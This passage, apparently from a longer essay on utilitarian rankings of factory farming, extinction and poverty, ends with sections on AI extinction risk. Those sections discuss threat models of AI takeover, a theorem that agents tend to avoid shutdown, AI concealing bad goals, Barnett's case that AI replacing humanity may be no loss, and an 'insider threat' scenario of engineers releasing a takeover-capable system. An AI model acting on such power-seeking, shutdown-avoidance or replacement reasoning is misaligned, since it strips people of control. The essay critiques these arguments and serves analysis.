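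Soil animals make the total even harder to settle. Grilo (2025), in *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?*, estimates that producing a kilogram of chicken requires about 29 days of chicken life, but also prevents about 54 million years of soil-animal life by using farmland that would otherwise support more ants, mites, nematodes and similar creatures. With an exponent of 0.5 and soil animals at a welfare level of -0.25, this prevents more than 80,000 times as much suffering as the chickens endure.

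Grilo therefore recommends eating more beef, which needs the most land of any food he considered. He adds that if soil nematodes have good lives, which he can easily imagine, farming more land would make things worse. On his figures, human extinction would return farmland to the wild, which would be a catastrophe if soil animals' lives are bad and an enormous benefit if they are good.

The size of these figures is open to doubt because Grilo assumed the level of -0.25 and relied on a language model's guesses about which habitats the farmland replaces. His numbers also imply that the suffering prevented each year by turning a square metre of wild land into farmland equals the yearly happiness of 62 people in full health. Many readers will take this as a sign that the range he gives nematodes is much too high. But someone who ignores worms and insects still has to consider the fish.

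A total utilitarian therefore can't infer from the table's negative total that human extinction would make the world better, or from human happiness alone that it would make the world worse. According to an interview by Qureshi and Wiblin, Mogensen takes the arguments for extinction seriously but concludes that we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

### The meat-eater problem

The same reasoning can apply to a single life. If a charity saves a child, she will probably eat animals for decades, and their suffering might outweigh her happiness. Effective altruists call this the meat-eater problem. Grilo estimated that farmed animals' welfare, which he assumed to be negative, was 4.6 times as large in magnitude as human welfare. On this estimate, a smaller human population would raise the total in the near term, if we ignore wild animals.

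That is a global average, and people in extreme poverty eat far less meat than most. A broiler lives for 0.145 years, so with a range of 0.332 and a level of -0.5, it subtracts about 0.024 full-welfare years. A poor farmer at 0.2 would have to eat more than eight broilers a year for their suffering to exceed her happiness. According to May, the average American eats 24 chickens a year. Their suffering subtracts 0.58, almost as much as a person at 0.6 adds.

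Suppose a child whose life is saved spends 20 years in poverty at a welfare level of 0.2, eating three broilers a year, and then 40 years at 0.6, eating as many as an American. Her life adds 28 full-welfare years and the chickens subtract about 25, so saving her is still slightly good. If in those 40 years she also accounts for an average person's share of farmed fish and shrimp, they subtract another 27 and make the total negative. So the answer again depends on fish and shrimp, and here also on whether she escapes poverty.

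One reply is that saving a child may not increase the population for long, because parents tend to have fewer children when more of them survive. Another is that the animals she eats may not live like factory-farmed broilers. A reader in Uganda, commenting on Fish's estimate, described chickens and goats that wander freely all day and seem content. Conditions on factory farms may also improve during her lifetime, and Grilo suggests richer people may be more willing to pay for better treatment of animals. But richer people also tend to eat more meat.

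One critic objected more bluntly that these calculations aren't useful if they keep implying that human development is bad. Grilo answered that he had said only that saving lives may be harmful in the near term, and that it could be beneficial overall. The critic's reaction is understandable, but we can't tell from an unwelcome conclusion which figure is wrong. Someone who thinks we must save the child regardless of what she will eat would do better to argue that she has a claim on us that a sum of welfare leaves out.

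A total utilitarian can also say that we can help chickens without letting the child die. We can save her and work to improve farms, which would also benefit the animals that other people eat. This answers anyone who thinks we should let her die, but it doesn't make the effect of saving her positive.

### How each theory ranks the three

The table below ranks the three evils from worst to least bad, using this section's numbers unless otherwise stated and taking a generation as 40 years. In one year, farming subtracts about 11 billion full-welfare years, extinction would subtract 4.7 billion from people, and extreme poverty and child mortality together subtract 0.4 to 0.5 billion. For extinction, the ranking counts only the loss to people. A total utilitarian judging whether extinction would be better overall must also count the farming it would end, which turns the loss of 4.7 billion into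 a net gain of 6.5 billion. These figures leave out wild animals.

Farming is especially harmful under critical-level utilitarianism because the view subtracts a fixed amount for every animal born, however short its life. Farmers kill roughly 640 billion chickens, pigs, cattle, fish and shrimp a year. A critical level of only 0.1 full-welfare years per animal would add 64 billion full-welfare years to the annual harm. Some defenders of the view want a lower critical level for animals with little sense of their own past and future. Mogensen replies that this brings back the repugnant conclusion, because a large enough population of ants would then be better than any population of excellent human lives.

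On strict person-affecting views, factory farming counts as much less bad. Ending it would mostly prevent animals from existing, which on these views benefits nobody. Only the animals already alive count, and most of them will be dead within about a year.

| Theory | One year | One generation | Long future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, Fish's weights | Farming, extinction, poverty | Farming, extinction, poverty | The same if farming lasts; extinction worst if farming ends within a few centuries |
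| Total, neuron weights | Extinction, poverty, farming | Extinction, poverty, farming | Extinction worst; the order of the others depends on which lasts longer |
| Average, with a vast background near zero | As on the total view with the same weights | As on the total view with the same weights | The same while the added population is small beside the background |
| Critical level, the same for all species | Farming, extinction, poverty | Farming, extinction, poverty | Farming worst while it lasts; extinction is worse still only if farming ends and future human lives are well above the critical level |
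| Strict person-affecting, death is a loss | Extinction and farming close, then poverty | Extinction, poverty, farming | As for one generation, if we count only those now alive |
| Strict person-affecting, death is no loss | Farming, poverty; extinction no evil | Poverty, farming; extinction no evil | As for one generation, if we count only those now alive |
| Asymmetry, if its judgements add up | Farming, extinction, poverty | Farming, extinction, poverty | Farming, poverty; extinction may be a gain |
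| Negative utilitarianism | Farming, poverty; extinction a gain | Farming, poverty; extinction a gain | Farming, poverty; extinction a gain |
| Lexical, agony outweighs any happiness | Farming, poverty, if farmed animals feel agony; extinction a gain | The same | The same |
| Lexical, excellent lives outweigh mild suffering | Extinction, poverty, farming, if farmed animals suffer only mildly | The same | The same |

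## From the size of a problem to where money does most

A ranking of evils by size doesn't tell a donor where to give. Suppose one problem destroys 1,000 units of welfare a year and a million dollars would shrink it by 0.1%, while another destroys 10 units a year and the same million would halve it. The money gains 1 unit a year if the donor spends it on the larger problem and 5 if she spends it on the smaller one. The quantity she needs is

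value per dollar = change in probability or extent × value at stake ÷ cost

Extinction either happens or doesn't, so money spent on preventing it changes its probability. Money spent on poverty or factory farming usually changes the size of the problem, such as the number of hens in cages. In both cases, a donor needs to know what the next dollar will achieve. The next dollar usually achieves less than the average past dollar, because donors tend to fund the best opportunities first.

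### An invented billion dollars

Suppose $1 billion would cut the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Both numbers are invented. If we count only the roughly 330 billion years that people now alive have left, the money saves 330 billion × 0.0001 = 33 million expected life-years, at about $30 each. At a welfare level of 0.6, that is about $50 per full-welfare year.

Bed nets cost about the same. Duffy estimated in 2023 that $1,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys the nets, averts 19.1 DALYs, or one for every $52.

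Cage-free campaigns, which press companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, look far cheaper. A Rethink Priorities researcher, commenting on the group's *Cross Cause Fund: Our First Distribution Round*, estimates that they help about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. Suppose each hen spends a year at -0.25 instead of -0.5, as in Rethink Priorities' invented example, and her welfare range is 0.332. A dollar then buys 10 × 0.332 × 0.25 = 0.83 full-welfare years, at about $1.20 each. That is about forty times as much as a dollar buys with either of the other two. But if we weight hens by their neurons, at 0.0026, a full-welfare year costs about $150 and the campaigns become the most expensive of the three.

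The figure of 10 hens combines two estimates. Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that The Humane League's cage-free work in 2025 helped 11 hens per dollar, with a range of 2 to 44. The Humane League's report gave 2 hens per dollar for 2015 to 2024, not counting how much its campaigns sped up the switch to cage-free. Rethink Priorities multiplied this second figure by 6 to 15 to account for the speed-up, then cut the result by 70% because the next dollar probably achieves less than past dollars did. It calls the 70% a rough guess. The cost per hen must also rise with spending, since a billion dollars at this rate would help ten billion hens.

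There is even less evidence for the figure of 0.01 percentage points. Campaigners can count the companies that have kept their promises, but nobody can observe a fall in the probability of extinction. If $1 billion lowered that probability by only 0.001 percentage points, each life-year would cost $300, about six times as much as with bed nets.

The sum for extinction also leaves out farmed animals. Under Fish's weights, including them would make preventing extinction a net loss unless farming ended soon enough.

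### Counting only people now alive

Gregory Lewis made a calculation of this kind in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) and got roughly $10,000 per life-year. He concluded that, on a person-affecting view, preventing extinction compares badly with the best global health charities but well with marginal health care spending in rich countries. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, later argued that work on existential and other catastrophic risks saves a life in the near term for between $125 and $1,250 in expectation. If each person saved has 40 years left, that is $3 to $31 per life-year.

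Lewis's and Lifland's estimates differ by a factor of at least 300. The number of years people have left can't explain much of that gap, so most of it must come from how far each thinks money can reduce the risk. With 330 billion life-years at stake, Lewis's figure implies that $1 billion would reduce the risk by about 0.00003 percentage points, and Lifland's implies a reduction of 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points.

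In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley and the researcher Carl Shulman argue that the United States could cut the risk of existential catastrophe over a decade by 0.1 percentage points for less than $400 billion, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify the expense. Counting only the 330 million or so Americans, the programme would save an expected 330,000 lives at about $1.2 million each. The US Department of Transportation valued a life saved at $11.8 million in 2021, about ten times as much.

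Counting the benefits to everyone now alive, however, the same programme costs about $1,200 per life-year, more than twenty times as much as bed nets. It could be well worth funding for a government even if it isn't the best use of a donor's money.

Thornley and Shulman deliberately leave out distant generations, because an argument that counts all of them would require extreme sacrifices from people now alive, which a democratic government couldn't impose. Voters may not support their more modest argument either, since the Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues ranked preventing extinction well below healthcare and poverty. But the researchers asked about importance, and someone could think healthcare is the most important issue and still want the next dollar to go to preventing extinction, because governments already spend so much on healthcare.

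### The next few generations

Duffy extended the count to everyone who will live in the next 120 to 180 years and gave later people no weight. She then invented twelve projects to reduce existential risk, each costing $100 million. The projects differ in how likely they are to change the risk at all, how likely any change is to be for the better, how much they would reduce the risk if they succeeded, and how much harm they would do if they backfired.

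One project has a 90% chance of changing the risk. If it does, there is a 55% chance that it lowers the risk by between 1 and 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars, and a 45% chance that it raises it by some fraction of that. If we take 4 as a typical cut and 1.2 as a typical backfire, the expected cut is

0.9 × (0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 1.2) = 1.5 basis points per billion dollars

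which agrees with her simulation. The table gives some of her results. "Low" welfare ranges are 0.01 to 0.04 for hens and 0.001 to 0.01 for shrimp, if they are sentient.

| Project | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Less ammonia in shrimp farms, ranges close to Rethink Priorities' | 1,471 |
| Cage-free campaigns, ranges close to Rethink Priorities' | 1,132 |
| Existential risk, 7.2 basis points per $1 billion | 844 |
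| Existential risk, 3.2 basis points | 374 |
| Existential risk, 1.5 basis points | 200 |
| Existential risk, 0.8 basis points | 88 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low ranges | 73 |
| Stunning shrimp before slaughter, ranges close to Rethink Priorities' | 38 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 19.1 |
| Less ammonia in shrimp farms, low ranges | 18.5 |
| Existential risk, 0.2 basis points | 13 |
| Stunning shrimp before slaughter, low ranges | 0.5 |

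Duffy treats any difference of less than tenfold as too close to call. By that standard, a project to reduce existential risk clearly beats bed nets only if it is expected to cut the risk by more than about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. With welfare ranges close to Rethink Priorities', only one of the twelve existential risk projects clearly beats cage-free campaigns. That project would cut the risk by 567 basis points per billion dollars, and Duffy calls it implausible. The shrimp project at the top of the table is also hypothetical.

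Her low range for hens is still several times the ratio of hen to human neurons, which is about 0.0026. Scaling her result down to that ratio gives about 11 DALYs per $1,000 for cage-free campaigns, fewer than for nets.

The table is also inconsistent about animals. Hens and shrimp count when a project helps them directly, but Duffy gave animals no weight when she valued human survival. She did this to test whether a simple case for reducing existential risk holds up without assumptions about animals or the distant future. But anyone who accepts the 1,132 for hens must also count the hens that people will keep in cages if humanity survives.

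### A future of uncertain length

Rethink Priorities also built a cross-cause model in 2023 that can count much longer futures. The user enters a range of possible values for each uncertain quantity, such as the cost of a project, the share of animals it reaches or the yearly risk of extinction in a given era. The program draws a random value from each range and calculates the DALYs averted per $1,000. It repeats this 150,000 times, and in some runs the project fails or backfires.

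By default, the model covers only the next thousand years. If the user extends that period, humans may settle other star systems, and nearly all the value of preventing extinction depends on how fast they spread and how long they last. How good each life is hardly affects the result. Given inputs the researchers find plausible, existential risk projects have the highest expected value in the long term, and the best animal projects do much better than the best global health projects.

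The first of these results is very unstable. With a long future, the average for existential risk projects swings between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 runs to the next, and stabilises only after billions of runs. A project that cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points would prevent extinction in only one or two of 150,000 runs, so the average depends on whether those runs happen to include a galactic civilisation. The model also draws each quantity independently. If projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would spread quickly, their expected value could be massively negative, and the model would not show it.

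The philosopher David Thorstad argues that even a long possible future may be worth less than it seems. His *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022) starts from a simple model in which every century that humanity survives is worth *v* and the risk of extinction in each century is *r*. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

Suppose we can remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk but can't change the risk in later centuries. Our chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* ÷ *r*, because we gain this century and the chance of all later ones. The value of the reduction is therefore

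f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The risk cancels out, so removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, whether that risk is 1% or 50%. A higher risk means there is more to remove, but it also means that the people we save will probably die out soon afterwards. In this model, a high risk therefore gives no extra reason to spend, although many people call for more spending on existential risk because they think the risk is high.

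The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils". On this view, the risk is high now because our technology has outgrown our ability to manage it, but the risk will fall to almost nothing if we survive this period. If so, surviving this century is worth far more.

The table applies both views to the hypothetical $1 billion that cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points. A century of 8.3 billion people at level 0.6 is worth 498 billion full-welfare years. Farmed animals again don't count.

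| Risk of extinction per century | Value of surviving this century (full-welfare years) | Cost per full-welfare year |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only people now alive | 199 billion | $50 |
| 20% forever | 2.5 trillion | $4 |
| 2% forever | 25 trillion | $0.40 |
| 20% for twenty centuries, then 0.1% | 9.6 trillion | $1 |
| 20% for this century, then 0.1% | 498 trillion | $0.02 |

If extinction risk stays at 20% per century, counting all future generations makes the billion dollars about 12 times as valuable as counting only people now alive. It is then as valuable as the same money spent on cage-free campaigns under Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges, within the precision of either figure. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, the money is 2,500 times as valuable. Twenty centuries at 20% would remove about 98% of that gain, so the reply requires the dangerous period to be short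 and the later risk to be very low.

Some people expect colonies on other planets to make the later risk that low. Colonies would protect us against asteroids, but perhaps not against a hostile superintelligence that could follow us. Others hope that an AI system that shares our goals would guard against later dangers. Such a system could arrive soon enough, but only if it can be built, and it would have to stay in control for thousands of centuries.

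Someone making the reply can also challenge the model's assumption that the value of a century stays constant. If each century were worth more than the last because the population kept growing, survival would be worth more than *v* ÷ *r* even if the risk stayed constant.

### Tiny probabilities

Whichever row is right, a single donor will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. At the invented rate, a gift of $1,000 has one chance in ten billion of preventing extinction. Bostrom's calculation with 10⁵² simulated lives relies on far smaller chances. Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if, for any certain good, it ranks some tiny chance of a large enough good higher. Total utilitarianism is fanatical when combined with maximising expected value.

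A low probability isn't a good objection in itself. The $1,000 is part of a much larger effort. The donor alone has a one in ten billion chance of making the difference, but everyone who contributes to the billion dollars together has a one in ten thousand chance. People vote for similar reasons. The objection is stronger when the chance would stay negligible however many people joined in, or when the number is only a guess. We have no evidence to distinguish a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point from zero, or from an equally small chance of making extinction more likely.

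But it is hard to refuse all such gambles consistently. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, 2021) explains why. A 99% chance of saving ten million life-years seems better than a certainty of saving one million, and a 98% chance of saving a hundred million seems better still. If we keep cutting the chance by 1% of its current value and making the prize ten times as large, then after 2,000 steps we have about two chances in a billion of a prize with more than 2,000 zeros. To avoid preferring that to the certain million, we must either reject one of the steps, each of which looks like an excellent trade, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. The sequence from torture to a sore hangnail raises the same kind of problem.

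A donor who counts only people now alive can largely avoid this problem. For her, preventing extinction would save at most 330 billion life-years, so for a donation to be worthwhile, its chance of preventing extinction can be small but not absurdly small. She can compare such a donation with buying a malaria net in the usual way.

### Attitudes to risk

Many donors worry that their money will achieve nothing or do harm. Duffy reran her comparison with three kinds of risk aversion.

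The first is an aversion to making no difference, which penalises a project that doesn't prevent a catastrophe and penalises it more if it causes one. Even a slight aversion makes every existential risk project with a 45% chance of backfiring worse than doing nothing. Projects with a 10% chance of backfiring remain worthwhile under small to moderate aversion, but most of the plausible ones fall to within a factor of ten of bed nets and of cage-free campaigns at low welfare ranges.

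A milder version gives a project credit for lowering the probability of catastrophe, even if no catastrophe would have happened without it. The donor is still averse to projects that might leave the risk unchanged or raise it. Projects that are likely to change the risk and unlikely to backfire do well. Projects with a 20% chance of having any effect, and a 45% chance of backfiring if they do, are usually worse than doing nothing when the donor is strongly averse. Shrimp projects also lose value, because shrimp may feel nothing.

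Someone can instead be averse to the worst states of the world, such as human extinction or widespread animal suffering, whoever causes or prevents them. This makes existential risk projects look better relative to the others, but not enough to change the overall conclusion. Cage-free campaigns do well under all three attitudes.

The first attitude is difficult for a total utilitarian to defend. The people who survive don't care which donor saved them, and a thousand donors who each refused a small chance of success for fear of wasting their money could together give up a near-certain success. The third attitude at least concerns how the world turns out, but it still departs from total utilitarianism, which under the usual rule for uncertainty ranks gambles by their expected welfare.

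### One fund for three causes

Rethink Priorities (2026) has since used this research to create the Cross-Cause Fund, which launched in May 2026. It pools donations and divides them among eight existing funds. Two work on global health, three on animals, and one each on nuclear weapons, biosecurity and AI safety. The first payout was just over $700,000.

The researchers estimate each fund's effects in six time periods (0–5, 5–10, 10–20, 20–100, 100–500 and more than 500 years from now) under eight risk profiles, which range from plain expected value to one that gives heavy extra weight to avoiding harm. They then score the funds under 14 worldviews. Each worldview consists of a set of weights for humans and animals, a weight for each time period, an attitude to risk and a view about how far AI might disrupt other work. The researchers assign each worldview a credence, which is their degree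 of confidence in it.

For each kind of effect, the score is

score = moral weight × sum over the six periods of (effect in the period × weight on the period)

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example of allocating $10 million under a worldview that counts only humans, has no aversion to risk and gives effects more than 500 years away a weight of 0.1. GiveWell's fund scores about 20,000. Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity fund, scores about 10³¹ and gets all the money. The 0.1 weight would have to fall to about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ for the two funds to tie.

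Changing only the attitude to risk reverses this. One risk profile gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, then rapidly less, reaching zero at the 99.9th. Under it, GiveWell's score falls by about 1% because its results don't depend on rare successes. The scores of the biosecurity, nuclear and AI safety funds all drop below zero because most of their value came from the best few outcomes, and GiveWell gets the whole $10 million.

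Suppose a donor is 80% confident in the sceptical profile and 20% confident in plain expected value. If she splits her budget in proportion to her confidence in each view, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. If she instead averages the scores, weighted the same way, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still far larger than 20,000. A total utilitarian would expect to use the second method, in which the view with the largest numbers determines the result almost regardless of how likely it is.

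The fund launched with nine methods of combining worldviews and took a weighted average of their recommendations. On a budget of $200 million, this gave 46% to animal welfare, according to a reader of the launch post, and the rest to global health and catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities says animals get a large share because there are so many of them, each costs little to help, and the results are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. In *Cross-Cause Fund*, it acknowledges that it is less confident in how it divides money among the catastrophic-risk funds, because that depends on how much of the total risk comes from each source.

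One reader of the launch post asked whether any weight on effects beyond 500 years would dominate a fund's score. Rethink Priorities agreed that any weight meaningfully above zero makes the scores of catastrophic-risk funds very large. It replied that five of the 14 worldviews, which together hold 30% of the credence, ignore everything beyond 100 years. This keeps those scores from determining the whole budget, but the split then depends heavily on how much credence the researchers gave those five worldviews, and no evidence can settle that number. The researchers also largely assume a "time of perils", in which risk is high now and falls later. They list this as a weakness because the risk might never fall.

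Grilo objected that the fund's public quiz, the Donor Compass, leaves out low animal weights. Users can say that only humans matter, which gives every animal a weight of zero. The next option gives a shrimp 0.1% of a human's weight, about a thousand times what its neuron count would imply. Someone who weights animals by neuron count therefore has no suitable answer, though with those weights helping shrimp is almost never the best use of money. Rethink Priorities replied that it had kept the quiz simple and that an advanced mode accepts any weights. That answers the objection for people who use the advanced mode, but most will probably take the quiz.

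Grilo also asked why the model includes effects five centuries away but not effects on ants and termites in the soil. Cage-free farms need a different amount of feed, which changes how much land farmers use and how many of these insects live there. Someone strongly averse to doing harm might then prefer doing nothing to funding cage-free campaigns. Rethink Priorities answered that researchers have standard methods for modelling extinction risk and broadly agree that reducing it is good, whereas nobody knows whether the effect on soil animals is good or bad. That agreement is mostly among people who work on extinction risk. It will be less reassuring to a total utilitarian who has seen how easily counting farmed animals can make the sum of welfare negative.

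Another reader worried that the researchers' backgrounds lean towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks, much as Kaufman had worried about the welfare ranges. Rethink Priorities' chief executive disputed that description, but said he thought no effective altruist organisation, including his own, was unbiased on this question. Rethink Priorities has also received grants from several of the organisations whose funds it now supports. It discloses this and publishes its inputs, so critics can check particular numbers.

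Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a later version of the model, which has six methods of combining worldviews. This version separates two reasons for giving distant effects less weight, which are that they may fade and that we may have no idea whether they are good or bad. It also records the chance that an animal has no moral status separately from how much the animal's welfare counts if it does have moral status, so a cautious donor can treat that chance as a risk.

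The launch version cut the scores of every fund outside AI safety by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI makes their work pointless. Rethink Priorities got that figure by informally asking several people, some of them at AI companies. One reader thought it might be too low, given how quickly AI is advancing. The chief executive replied that even a 90% cut would send little more money to AI safety. The same cut would lower the scores of the biosecurity and nuclear funds, and a worldview averse to long shots would still not fund AI safety, however low the other funds' scores fell.

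## Which AI safety work the comparison favours

In the hypothetical example, spending a billion dollars cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. That figure is more plausible if the risk is high to begin with. A programme that removes a thousandth of the risk from AI cuts it by 0.01 points if the risk is 10%, but by only 0.001 points if it is 1%.

### How likely AI is to kill everyone

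Estimates of this risk range from less than 1% to near certainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI safety researchers who argued in a 2025 book for a global ban on advanced AI, are at the high end. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says they regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. Ord's estimate was about 10%. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 5%. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who opposes pausing development, puts his chance of being killed by AI in the next twenty years at roughly 4%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 0.38%.

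The table shows what a full-welfare year costs if $1 billion removes a thousandth of the risk. It counts only people now alive.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Roughly the view of | Cost per full-welfare year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Yudkowsky and Soares | $5 |
| 10% | Ord | $50 |
| 5% | Median AI researcher, 2023 | $100 |
| 4% | Barnett | $125 |
| 3% | Median expert, 2022 | $170 |
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster, 2022 | $1,300 |

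Bed nets cost about $50, so a donor who counts only people now alive should prefer AI safety if she agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, and nets if she agrees with the superforecasters. These risk estimates don't all measure the same thing, though. Ord's covers any existential catastrophe, and the 2023 survey's covers extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. If half of all AI takeovers left some people alive, a 10% chance of takeover would mean a 5% chance of extinction. The survey and the tournament are also several years old, which is a long time in this field.

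### A challenge to the main argument

None of these numbers comes from observed frequencies, so much depends on the arguments behind them. One of the two most prominent is the argument from power-seeking. In a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, it runs roughly as follows:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that are powerful and pursue goals.
2. They will have strong incentives to build them.
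3. It will be much harder to build such systems with the right goals than to build ones that merely look attractive to use.
4. Some systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the usual argument for steps 3 and 4, that power helps with almost any goal. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems value power so highly, and everything else so little, that they would accept the permanent ruin of humanity to get it. Slightly wrong goals aren't enough, since a system that valued green tea a little too highly would be misaligned but harmless.

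Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. In the best-known model, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, an agent assigns a value to each state it could reach. For most ways of shuffling those values among the states, the agent does better by keeping its options open than by letting itself be shut down. Thorstad replies that we learn little about the values a system will actually have by counting these shuffles. For example, shuffling his own values might produce someone who enjoys robbing old ladies, but that doesn't make him likely to become such a person.

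He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. The same counting implies that most agents would enter this network. If so, the danger is easy to remove, but if they would recognise the trick and stay out, the counting is a poor guide to their behaviour.

Thorstad's criticism of the theorem is more convincing than his evidence that AI systems will have decent values. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right reasons. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do while pursuing a goal for weeks, especially since, as he acknowledges, a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them.

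Refuting an argument for a high risk also doesn't show that the risk is low. Someone who had relied heavily on the power-seeking argument might reasonably lower her estimate from 10% to, say, 3%. Thorstad thinks such doubts make work on poverty and global health relatively more attractive. That is right for donors who count only people now alive. For a total utilitarian who expects a long and safe future after this century, preventing extinction was thousands of times cheaper than bed nets per unit of welfare, so it would still be far cheaper if the risk were a third as high.

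### Four outcomes under one name

A total utilitarian also has to ask what would exist after AI killed everyone. People use "AI extinction" for at least four different outcomes:

- Humans die and other animals survive.
- All life dies.
- AI systems with good experiences replace humans.
- AI systems with no experiences, or bad ones, replace humans.

People now alive lose about 199 billion full-welfare years in every case, so the cases differ in what comes later. The table gives yearly totals in billions of full-welfare years, using Fish's weights for animals and leaving out wild ones. The AI totals are for a trillion systems with the same welfare range as people, at a welfare level of 0.6 if their experiences are good and -0.1 if they are bad. All the numbers for AI systems are invented.

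| World | People | Farmed animals | AI systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | +4.74 | -11.25 | 0 | -6.51 |
| Humans dead, wild animals alive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All life dead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI systems with good experiences | 0 | 0 | +600 | +600 |
| AI systems with no experiences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI systems with bad experiences | 0 | 0 | -100 | -100 |

The worlds that score zero differ only in their wild animals, and nobody knows whether those animals' lives are good on balance. An AI system that covered the Earth with power stations and data centres would kill wild animals as well as us, while one that moved into space might leave them more room. In the last row, quite mild suffering in each system adds up to about nine times the suffering on today's farms.

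To a total utilitarian, extinction matters to the extent that AI systems left to themselves would create a worse future than people would. Today's world is the wrong baseline because people, if they survive, could also create a trillion happy digital minds, or a trillion miserable ones.

### Would replacement be a loss?

Barnett argues that total utilitarians have no special reason to expect a human future to be better than one run by AI systems. The usual case for delaying AI, as he presents it, is that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, so even a small reduction in its probability is worth more than getting the benefits of technology sooner, and delay gives researchers time to make AI safer. He thinks this reasoning holds for an asteroid strike, which would leave nobody behind, but that an AI takeover would leave a civilisation run by AI systems. If those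 systems can feel, an impartial utilitarian has to count their welfare just like ours.

He compares the change to ordinary generational turnover, since everyone now alive will die anyway and leave the world to people who don't yet exist. He agrees that AI killing everyone would be terrible for the people who died, but he thinks anyone who finds it far worse than turnover, for reasons beyond those deaths, values the human species for its own sake. He tests this with a choice between two scenarios. In the first, everyone alive gets another hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens inherit the Earth. In the second, everyone suffers horribly for two years and dies in pain, but new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but the second adds so much misery that we can learn little from the choice about how much they care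 whether humanity survives.

Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay on the grounds that AI systems won't be conscious, or that their goals will lead to less happiness than ours. But he thinks people have offered little evidence for either claim.

Some of Barnett's critics reply that the evidence isn't evenly balanced. We know that people are conscious, but not whether AI systems are. Future generations will share our genes and much of our culture, which makes them more likely to care about the things we care about. Barnett answers that engineers will train AI systems on human data, so the systems may inherit our values too. He also thinks the uncertainty could favour AI, since an AI civilisation might turn out much better than ours.

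To see what this does to the sum, let *k* be the expected value of a future run by AI systems, as a fraction of the value of a future run by people. If the human future is worth *V*, replacement loses

V × (1 − k)

If there is a 50% chance that AI systems feel nothing and a 50% chance that their future is as good as ours, *k* is 0.5 and preventing replacement is worth half as much as preventing an asteroid strike, which is still an enormous amount with *V* in the trillions. But someone who gives a 20% chance to AI systems producing ten times as much welfare as people, and otherwise expects them to produce none, gets a *k* of 2 and should welcome the takeover. Nobody has good enough evidence to determine which of these estimates is right.

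Instead of guessing at *k*, a utilitarian would do better to reply that if people survive and keep control, they can study whether AI systems feel anything before deciding how many to create. If they find that digital minds can be very happy, they can still create a great many of them. A takeover removes the chance to find out first. Keeping humanity alive therefore preserves most of the value of Barnett's best case and avoids much of the risk of the worst one. This reply depends on people being willing to act on what they learn, and their treatment of chickens gives some reason to doubt that they would be.

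### Utilitarians as an insider threat

*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in September, treats this way of thinking as a public danger. It argues that many influential people at AI companies are utilitarians or lean that way, and that they might risk human survival for the sake of blissful AI systems, even if they don't want anyone to die. For example, if voters decided to keep humans in charge of everything, a utilitarian engineer who thought this would deprive future AI systems of an enormous amount of happiness might release a system able to take over. The essay calls such people an "insider threat" and suggests that the government might one day block their influence.

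The essay describes a distinction that Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes drew between "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life that began on Earth, and "hx-risk", a threat to humans specifically. A future in which people vanish and happy AI systems spread through space is a disaster in terms of hx-risk but hardly one in terms of x-risk. The essay also criticises a paper in which Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to AI systems with a huge capacity for happiness and 0.01% to people.

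The essay is right about what total utilitarianism implies, but its evidence that this leads people to do dangerous things is weak. It mentions friendships and marriages between people at AI companies and leading effective altruists, but these relationships don't show much about what any of them would do. It also cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. The essay gives no survey to support his estimate.

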